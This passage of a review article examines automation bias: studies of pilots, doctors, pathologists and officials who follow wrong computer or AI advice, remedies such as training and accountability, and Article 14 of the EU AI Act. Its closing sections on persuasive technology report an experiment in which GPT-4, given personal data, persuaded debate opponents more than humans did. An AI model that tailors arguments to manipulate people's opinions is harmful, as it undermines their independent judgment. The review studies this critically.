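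The study does not show when the false memories formed. The computer's message may have led pilots to misread the instruments at the time, or it may have affected only their memory, if they later filled in the signs that normally come with a fire.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced pilots in this study were more susceptible to omission errors. This may be because they had spent more years with systems that usually worked, but the study did not test that explanation.

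### Answers before and after advice

Medical researchers measure commission errors more directly by having a doctor give two answers about the same patient, one before seeing a computer's advice and one after. If the doctor changes a correct answer to match wrong advice, the advice has clearly done harm. This method doesn't suit pilots, who would remember their first attempt if they flew the same approach again.

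Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt used this method in a study published in 2014. They gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each. The doctors chose a drug, saw advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their choice. After seeing the advice, they switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

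The 5.2% looks small partly because it is a share of all cases. The doctors had a right answer to abandon in only about half of them, and they abandoned it in about 10% of that half. The rate would be higher still as a share of the cases in which the doctor was right and the advice was wrong. Studies can use different denominators, so their rates are hard to compare even when the researchers call all of them automation bias.

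In a 2012 systematic review, the same three researchers found 74 relevant studies, many of them medical. In the studies that recorded answers before and after advice, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6–11% of cases. They also pooled the few studies that compared people who received wrong advice with people who received none, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, if 30% of unaided doctors would get a case wrong, about 38% would do so with wrong advice.

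A more recent experiment with pathologists produced a similar figure. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with an estimate from AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to overturn a correct evaluation. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

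The method may measure a lower rate than occurs in practice. Recording a first answer makes the doctor examine the case, whereas in ordinary work a doctor may see the computer's answer straight away and never form an independent one. People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just written down. The method is also of little use for studying omission errors, because the doctor has already searched for the problem without help.

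### Advice from the start

In a mammography study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. From the start, each image came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

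| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Wrong advice misled the most experienced radiologists less often, but they still got more than half of the images with wrong advice wrong. These drops in accuracy are far larger than the 5–11% in the studies where doctors answered before seeing the computer's advice.

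Nobody in the study classified the images without a suggestion, so each fall measures the difference between right and wrong suggestions. Part of it may come from right suggestions raising the figures in the first column above what the radiologists could do alone, rather than from wrong suggestions misleading them.

An older study of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, shows how much an unaided comparison matters. In 2003 Theodore Tsai and colleagues reported on 30 hospital residents who read traces with and without the computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, the residents agreed with it 68% of the time when they could see it and made the same mistake 35% of the time when they could not. They would therefore have made about half of these errors without the computer. The difference of 33 percentage points is still a large effect, but a study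 without the unaided condition would have made it look about twice as large.

Fewer people seem to accept wrong interpretations when there is a real patient to treat. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs to correct the rhythm or thin the blood.

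### When a medical aid misses something

Doctors also make omission errors. In a 2004 study of breast screening, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues examined how film readers handled cancers missed by a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers who used the program detected 21% of these cancers, while other readers who saw the same images without it detected 46%. The researchers had picked unusually difficult images, so these are not the rates for ordinary screening. The readers who used the program seem to have treated the absence of marks as a sign that the image was normal. Alberdi (2009) later analysed how omission errors come about in this kind of screening.

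*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated hospital system. It measured both kinds of error, as well as the benefit of correct alerts. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts reduced the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38 percentage points compared with having alerts switched off. When alerts were switched on but none appeared, the share who missed the error was 33 points higher than with alerts off. Two-thirds of the students acted on false alerts.

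This resembles the 1999 experiment, with a large gain where the aid works and a large loss where it does not. The net effect in hospitals depends on how often each happens. A system that catches nearly every dangerous prescription could prevent far more harm than it causes, even if doctors stop looking for the ones it misses.

Interruptions and harder scenarios did not change how often students made these errors. This is surprising because people in the complacency experiments monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as reading scans and electrocardiograms. One possible reason is that checking a prescription or a scan is hard work. A person watching four gauges can see a fault at a glance, but a radiologist may have to search for a tumour even without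 time pressure.

### Doctors and wrong answers from a language model

Language models can give reasons for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. In a randomised trial reported in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors in Pakistan responded when that advice was wrong. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group advice without errors and inserted errors into the other group's advice on three cases.

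The average diagnostic score was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial of this kind as a clear demonstration that a language model can influence clinical judgment even when the model is wrong.

Qazi's trial does demonstrate that, but as with the mammograms, every doctor in it had advice. A group without advice might have scored above or below 73%, so the trial cannot show that the faulty advice was worse than none. The researchers also inserted the errors deliberately, so the result suggests what happens when a model is wrong but doesn't indicate how often doctors can expect errors.

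The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, discussed automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It defined the bias as the tendency to trust AI output without sufficient scrutiny, and described the evidence on people's reliance on AI as early. One of its main examples was a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

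The report's definition is looser than Mosier and Skitka's because it does not require contrary evidence to be within reach. Someone who accepts a chatbot's account of an obscure battle, with no easy way to check it, shows too little scrutiny under the newer definition but makes no commission error under the older one. The looser definition suits chatbots, which people often consult on subjects they know little about. Because of this difference, error rates from cockpits, where a pilot could look at another instrument, do not carry over directly.

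### Public officials

Officials who use a computer's prediction to decide about benefits, schooling or policing can do serious harm by following it uncritically. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow such predictions uncritically. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction about each teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

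In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also found that people were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this *selective adherence*.

The third experiment, with 1,345 participants, was the only one to test civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either and showed no selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before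 the scandal for comparison.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe their result as finding no automation bias, but they measured something different from Skitka and colleagues. They compared an algorithm with a human expert, which tests whether people defer more to a computer than to a person. People can rely too much on both, in which case the experiment will find no difference even though they make wrong decisions. The result is therefore compatible with students following 65% of a computer's wrong directives. It is more similar to the results of the personality-profile experiments, in which the label "computer" also made little difference.

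Police officers seem to be selective in another way. In 2023, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen reported a survey experiment in which 124 Dutch officers were more willing to trust and follow an AI's recommendation when it matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendation did not increase their trust in it. Officers who accept only advice they already agree with will seldom let a computer overrule a sound judgment, but they also won't let it correct a mistaken one.

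## Why people follow wrong recommendations, and what makes them check

It is harder to explain why a student would follow a directive that a gauge on the same screen contradicts than why a police officer would accept only advice he already agrees with. When Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in 1996, they offered three explanations. People may want to save mental effort, treat the computer as an authority, or feel that it has taken over some of their responsibility. Critics of computers had made versions of all three complaints by the mid-1970s, but Mosier and Skitka drew on social psychology, so their work shares only its subject with that of the critics.

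The explanations call for different remedies. Putting a gauge in a prominent place should help people who don't bother to look for it, but it will do little for people who see the gauge and believe the computer anyway, or who feel the outcome is no longer their concern.

### Effort or authority?

Norbert Wiener blamed "intellectual laziness" in 1964. Skitka and her colleagues gave a milder version of this explanation, quoted in Aviation Today, writing that "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." If they are right, the student who presses the wrong button did not look at the gauge, and would have pressed the right one if someone had read the gauge aloud.

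Christopher Freeman thought that people gave a forecast unearned respect because it had been through a computer, and Joseph Weizenbaum described officials who believed false reports about Cambodia for the same reason. If such respect explains why people follow wrong recommendations, reading the gauge aloud should make little difference, because they may know what it shows and still discount it.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that gave people both pieces of information. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, while Skitka varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and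 the gauges. The reliabilities were 50%, 80% and a top value that her report gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others.

Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference. They generally went with the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The averages were just as close to zero in a scenario about a car with possible engine trouble (69 students) and one about an overheating nuclear reactor (61 students).

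Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at other information, rather than because they look at it and discount it. She found this encouraging, since a designer can make information easier to notice but can't easily change what people believe about computers.

The scenarios are weak support for that conclusion. The students had no aircraft to steer, and they read the reliabilities as percentages in a single sentence, whereas pilots have no such figures on the instrument panel. With those percentages in front of them, it would have been strange to choose a source that was right 50% of the time over one that was right 80% of the time. An average of zero can also result from people leaning in opposite directions. In the aircraft scenario, the most common individual averages were −0.33 and +0.33, so some students favoured the gauges and others the computer.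 Those who favoured the computer were slightly more closed-minded on a personality test, but this did not hold in the other scenarios.

In both the car and reactor scenarios, one source recommended an action, such as stopping the car, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow whichever source favoured action, a tendency that none of the three explanations covers. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated that one was needed. However, students were no longer inclined to stop the car if it meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood.

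In the flight experiments, the computer's wrong directives always called for an action, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different one. Some commission errors may therefore come from a preference for acting when in doubt. The same preference could also have influenced the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message.

### How much people expect of a computer

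Researchers can test for authority more directly by asking people how well they expect a computer to do. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe an experiment in which people had to spot camouflaged soldiers in 200 photographs. The researchers told half the participants that a computer program would help them, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's answers. They told everyone that the help was imperfect. On average, people expected about 14 errors from the program and 46 from the previous participant.

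The critics described this belief, and people held it before anyone had seen the program work. It isn't obviously foolish, because each photograph appeared for only three-quarters of a second, and a program might well detect more in that time than another student would. But the belief may not last, since Skitka's students underrated their aid after using it.

People may also rely on a computer's advice without thinking it better than a person's. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much. If people can rely on advice they rate lower, awe of computers cannot fully explain their reliance.

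After a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance. They thought commission errors came partly from failing to take in other information and partly from believing that the aid's judgment was superior. This explanation gives authority a larger role than the scenarios had suggested.

### Passing on responsibility

Ted Nelson complained in 1970 about people who excused their choices by saying that the computer required them. Admiral Moorer made this kind of excuse when he said that the military had become slaves to its computers. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) quotes a similar worry from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wrote in 1983 that users may feel that "the machine is in complete control" and disclaim responsibility for errors.

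Nelson and Moorer were concerned with what people say after a decision, but Mosier and Skitka suggested that people also feel less responsible while making it, and so try less hard. Psychologists call this *social loafing* when it happens in groups of people. In one experiment, people who worked in groups of three to watch a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. A person working with a computer may loaf too, if the computer counts as another member of the group.

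Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid provides some evidence for this. The more students agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility", the more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66) they made. Nothing else she asked about correlated as strongly with commission errors. But the students answered after the flights, and those who remembered relying on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

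Adding a second person might not help if shared responsibility weakens checking. Skitka tested this with 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as the pilot, who steered and pressed the buttons, and both were responsible for watching the map and gauges. The second student also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

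Pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either kind of error, though two people watching independently should do much better than one. Across the whole experiment, participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If each member of a pair missed 31%, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The students may have left the watching to each other, or the co-pilots may have been too busy with their multiplication to watch, but the experiment can't show which.

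### Holding people to account

If people make errors because they pass responsibility to the computer, holding them accountable for their decisions should reduce those errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

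Cummings reports that in the experiment from 2000, students who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. The benefit appeared when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so what they were accountable for seems to have mattered.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable.

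Perhaps the experimenter's attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no effect because they already expected to answer for the safety of an aircraft. Students in a laboratory usually have no such responsibility. The difference between the pilots who felt accountable and those who didn't is only a correlation, since careful people may both feel more accountable and check more often.

Even the student results don't prove that people were passing responsibility to the computer. Accountability should also help if the problem was laziness, because someone who expects to explain a decision has a good reason to work harder on it.

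Cummings adds a moral dimension to the responsibility explanation, arguing that a computer interface can act as a *moral buffer* that lets people distance themselves from harm they cause. Her main example is weapons. During the Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The displays were confusing and often wrong, the operators lacked training, and they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. But these facts better fit Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that act too fast for people to correct, since they don't show that the operators felt less responsible.

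She also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, so that nobody can leave the work to somebody else. Skitka's results with crews do not support this, because pairs did no worse than people working alone.

### Orders, reminders and training

The crew experiment also tested three kinds of training. One group learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the map and gauges. Another learned that they *must* check them. A third received the same order and also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

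People who had learned that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. The on-screen reminder had no significant effect on how many wrong directives people followed. None of the training changed how many unannounced events people missed.

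Explaining the problem worked better than giving an order. The aid's directive may help by giving people something specific to check at a specific moment. When the aid gives no directive, people would have to keep watching everything, and knowing about omission errors does not make that easier. Even after the best training, people still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the experiment did not show whether the benefit lasts.

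People may be more likely to check a computer's advice if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been told about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported on 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small, but its result is consistent with how quickly people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it err.

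### Advice before or after a decision

People who see a computer's answer first may have less reason to look for their own. Dzindolet and colleagues found indirect evidence for this by comparing two sets of experiments that used 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. About half of the photographs included a soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain.

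In one experiment, participants saw the program's answer, "present" or "absent", before giving their own. The researchers told them how often the program was right, which was 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Participants' error rate was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. If they had ignored the program, the two rates should have been about the same. The program's reliability did not change this pattern.

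Dzindolet and colleagues took these rates to mean that people were more prone to misuse the program than to disuse it. That is true for any one picture, but when the program is usually right, ignoring it can still cause most of the errors. If the program is right on 90% of 200 pictures, then at these rates people would make about 5 errors on the 20 pictures it gets wrong and about 23 on the 180 it gets right. This calculation is rough because the researchers worked out the rates from people's confidence ratings as well as their answers.

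In other experiments, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before they saw the program's answer. After all 200 pictures, they could earn a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer on ten pictures chosen at random. They chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's. Among those who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

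The researchers suggested that seeing advice first leads to misuse, and that deciding first removes this effect and leaves people prone to disuse. But the two experiments also differed in what they measured. One measured answers to individual pictures, where a person could accept the program's advice on some and reject it on others. The other measured a single all-or-nothing choice about pay at the end. Neither result shows what the same people would have done with the advice in the opposite order.

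The choice about pay may not have measured trust. Some participants wrote that they ought to be paid for their own work, and one thought this was more "fair". A person can believe a program is better at finding soldiers and still not want to be paid for what it found. About 17% of those working with the program gave reasons of this kind, compared with 44% of those whose helper was another person. But 23% of participants in one experiment said they trusted the program less than themselves.

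Testing the effect of order requires randomly assigning people to see the same advice before or after answering, then comparing their final answers. *First Impressions* (2026) varied the order of AI-written summaries and user reviews. The summaries influenced opinions most when people saw them first, especially if the summaries were negative. When people had already read the reviews, an AI summary often did not change their opinion. This is better evidence that order matters, but opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether seeing advice later prevents mistakes.

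### An explanation based on attention

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are largely the same problem of attention. They argued that in both cases people give too little attention to the information that would reveal the computer's mistake.

Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer's reliability and consistency, together with a person's own attitudes, make that person more or less inclined to rely on it.
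2. When other work competes for attention, the person takes some away from checking the computer.
3. The person then looks at less of the other information, or looks at it without really taking it in.
4. If the computer happens to be right, nothing bad follows, and the person is inclined to check even less next time. A noticeable failure has the opposite effect.

The third step covers the pilots who looked at the right display without understanding it, and perhaps those who remembered signs of a fire when none had appeared. Being too lazy to look doesn't adequately explain either group's mistakes.

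Authority can still matter under this account. In experiments published in 2012, Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch tracked which readings people opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis. The results suggested that some people had not checked everything, some had seen the contradictory readings without taking them in, and some had noticed them and discounted them. Skitka's two alternatives, failing to look and discounting, were therefore too narrow, because they left out people who looked but did not take in what they saw.

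Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as beginners. Skitka's results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a reduction of a third could still be useful.

### When checking pays

All these explanations assume that people check too little. As Neville Moray objected to the complacency experiments, a missed error does not prove that. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people decide whether to rely on a system by considering how often it is right, how often they would be right themselves, and what is at stake. In the simplest case, where a check always reveals a mistake, it is worth checking a recommendation if

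*(1 − reliability) × loss from a mistake > cost of checking*.

Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs 10 points and checking costs 0.5. The table gives the results for three levels of reliability.

| Reliability | Expected loss without checking | Cost of checking | Better policy |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.5 | Check |
| 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Check |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Don't check |

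Checking recommendations is worthwhile only when their reliability is below 0.95. At 0.97, it is sensible never to check, even though a person who never checks will follow every wrong recommendation.

At a reliability of 0.94, checking has only a small advantage, which disappears if checks are imperfect. If a check reveals only four out of five mistakes, it saves 0.48 points on average, which is less than the points lost by checking. Whether people check also depends on how reliable they think the computer is. Skitka's students guessed that about 82% of their aid's directives were right, which would make checking clearly worthwhile with the values in the table. But the students lost almost nothing by making mistakes, so a glance at the gauge may not have seemed worthwhile at any level of reliability.

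If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when checking is easier or mistakes have worse consequences. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023, in five studies with 731 people who used a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. How hard the task was, how hard the AI's explanation was to understand and how much money was at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. This is good evidence that reliance is partly a choice, but it doesn't show that people choose well. They could check more when checking gets easier or the stakes rise, and still check far too little.

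The calculation also uses the program's average accuracy for every recommendation. A program that is right 97% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time in unusual conditions, such as the two Texas storms that could merge. A pilot who followed its recommendations unchecked in those conditions would lose an average of 3 points each time, six times as many as by checking. A sensible pilot would therefore accept routine advice and check the rest, which requires some idea of when the program is likely to fail.

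The objection is weakest when somebody else suffers the loss. An official who wrongly refuses a benefit may lose nothing, while the family that applied for it loses its income. Not checking may then be rational for the official but bad for everyone else. Accountability can correct this by making the official bear part of the loss. At a reliability of 0.97, raising the official's loss from 10 points to 20 would raise the expected loss to 0.6 points and make checking worthwhile.

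Better AI may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as systems improve, their remaining mistakes become more convincing and harder to detect. People then have less reason to check, because the system is more reliable and checking takes more effort. But if they also use the system for more important decisions, the mistakes they miss could do more harm.

### Do explanations help?

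Explanations don't always help people catch a computer's mistakes. Weizenbaum had complained that nobody could disagree with a program that gave no reasons, but in 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People who don't examine an explanation may take it as evidence that the AI is competent.

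The maze experiments suggest that an explanation is useful when it makes the answer easier to check. Highlighting the route lets a person see at a glance whether it runs into a wall, whereas a long paragraph that takes as much effort to follow as the maze itself doesn't help. Most explanations of a medical diagnosis or a legal argument are probably more like the paragraph.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Conversation lets people ask questions and raise objections, but its results are also mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites studies in which dialogue led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations did, and others in which it led to overreliance when the AI was wrong.

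### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept a recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown a recommendation and an explanation, though they still accepted some of it.

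People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants customers to enjoy its product has little reason to adopt them. The people the designs helped most already enjoy thinking hard and may need the help least.

Answering first may help partly because it gives people a judgment to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people solving visual puzzles had given a different answer from the AI's. For each additional point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch fell by 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching at one level of confidence would have about a 37% chance at the next level up. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

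In an analysis that took into account whether the person and the AI were right, confidence made people resist good advice as well as bad. Answering first is therefore most useful when people can judge their own accuracy fairly well. When they are confidently wrong, it may lead them to reject good advice (disuse) instead of relying too much on the AI (misuse).

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest smaller obstacles, such as an extra click before a person can accept an answer. These can slow people down, but Skitka's results with the "Verify" prompt are a reason to test each one. People may stop reading a warning after they have clicked through it many times.

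### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now refers to automation bias by name. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026, but the Commission later proposed a postponement.

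Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Skitka's training achieved it, but people still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as before. Awareness also doesn't give an overworked official more time to check. Other parts of the article may help more, since people can override a system only if it gives them a real opportunity. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

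Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can make exceptions for policing and border control. Skitka's results are a reason to take the requirement for separate checks seriously, because her pairs shared a screen and a task, and the second person made no measurable difference. An official who can see that a colleague has already approved a match may not check it carefully.

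Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the awareness requirement would be difficult to enforce, and that it puts the duty mainly on the companies that supply AI, although the workplace also affects how people use it. When an official accepts a wrong recommendation, the file will often look the same whether the official was careless or checked properly and made an honest mistake. The problem would be easier to measure across many decisions. An organisation could plant known errors among its system's recommendations, as the psychologists did, and count how many its staff catch.

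## How computers persuade through conversation and personal tailoring

A decision aid is supposed to give correct advice, and people go wrong when they accept its mistakes. Some programs are instead designed to change people's minds. People feared such programs before researchers studied decision aids, and one early fear concerned a presidential election.

### The Simulmatics Corporation and the 1960 election

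In 1959 Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to simulate how voters would respond to a campaign. The historian Jill Lepore describes its work for the Democrats in an essay on Bunk. The company's scientists, led by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, gathered election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. They sorted issues into 52 clusters and voters into 480 types, such as Catholic women on low incomes in eastern cities who usually voted Democratic. The computer stored how people of each type had answered pollsters.

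The scientists could then test how a campaign move would affect each type. For example, they asked what would happen if John F. Kennedy's Catholicism dominated the election. Roughly, the simulation moved Protestant Democrats to Richard Nixon in proportion to the anti-Catholic answers their type had given, moved some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy, and added up the votes in each state. These rules were the scientists' own assumptions about how people with conflicting loyalties would vote. The computer only worked out what followed from them, a point Christopher Freeman later made about *The Limits to Growth*.

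The company concluded that Kennedy should confront anti-Catholic prejudice openly and take a firm stand on civil rights. He did both and narrowly won. *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020) recounts that in December 1960 Harper's Magazine credited the victory to a top-secret computer called the "People Machine". According to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*, the public reaction was almost entirely hostile. People thought the machine gave Kennedy an unfair and perhaps sinister advantage, and they disliked the company for categorising them like things. Eugene Burdick's 1964 novel *The 480* is named after the 480 voter types.

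Historians now credit the company with much less influence. Kennedy acted in line with its advice, but he had human advisers who could have recommended the same things. Lepore notes in an essay on History News Network that Theodore White, who wrote the best-known account of the campaign, disavowed the simulator's influence on his first page. Pool and his colleague Robert Abelson later reported a correlation of 0.82 between the simulation and the actual vote in states outside the South. That is a good forecast, but its accuracy is not evidence that the simulation changed any votes. The company was bankrupt by August 1970, and Digital Trends concludes that it "didn't really succeed in its grand plans". Lepore considers it important mainly because so many later companies took up its mission of collecting data and targeting messages.

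### Fogg's persuasive technology

Simulmatics advised politicians, who then tried to persuade voters. In the late 1990s B. J. Fogg, who had studied with Clifford Nass at Stanford, began to study computers that persuade people directly. He called the field *captology*, from "computers as persuasive technologies", and described three roles a computer can play. As a tool, it makes something easier to do. A heart-rate monitor, for example, helps someone exercise at the right intensity. As a medium, it provides an experience, such as caring for a doll that cries at all hours until the teenager looking after it responds. As a social actor, it can praise or encourage people, who may respond as they would to a person.

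Fogg defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. Because an attempt requires an intention and computers had none, he looked for the intention in whoever made a product, gave it to somebody else, or chose to use it. For example, a runner who buys a heart-rate monitor is in this sense persuading herself.

This limit gave the field a manageable subject, since nearly every technology changes behaviour somehow. Television, for example, can make people tired by keeping them up late, though it isn't designed to do so. But the limit also excluded one of James Moor's main concerns, that a programmer might build in a bias without meaning to.

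In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight ethical principles for the people who design persuasive technology. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The intended outcome would be ethical if it came about without the technology.
2. The designers' motives would be acceptable in ordinary persuasion.
3. Designers take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably predict.
4. They respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
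5. They examine closely any product that passes personal information to a third party.
6. They disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The product does not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Designers never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

The crying doll is a good test of these principles. Schools used it to discourage teenage pregnancy, which is an ethical aim, and told pupils what it was for. In 2016 Sally Brinkman and colleagues published a randomised trial of a programme built around such a doll in 57 Australian schools. By the age of 20, 17% of the girls in the programme had been pregnant at least once, compared with 11% of the others. The designers could hardly have predicted this, so they would not have violated the third principle.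 After the trial, though, a school that kept using the programme would be responsible for the result. Because the principles cover only intended and foreseeable effects, a product can satisfy them while having the opposite of its intended effect, until somebody runs an experiment.

### Debating GPT-4

Language models can argue one side of a debate and tailor what they write to the person they are addressing. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested how much this tailoring adds to their persuasiveness. They recruited 900 Americans for 600 text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education,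 employment status and political affiliation.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. This figure is an increase in odds, not the share of people who changed their minds. When GPT-4 with the data and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

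The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4's results with and without the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the odds were about 49% higher with the data. The original article called this difference significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error that changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. The true effect could be anything from slightly negative to more than a doubling of the odds, so the experiment does not establish that tailoring helped.

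In October 2026, a month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cited the larger figure, 81.2%, as the advantage of a persuader with personal data over one without it. The figure compared GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it.

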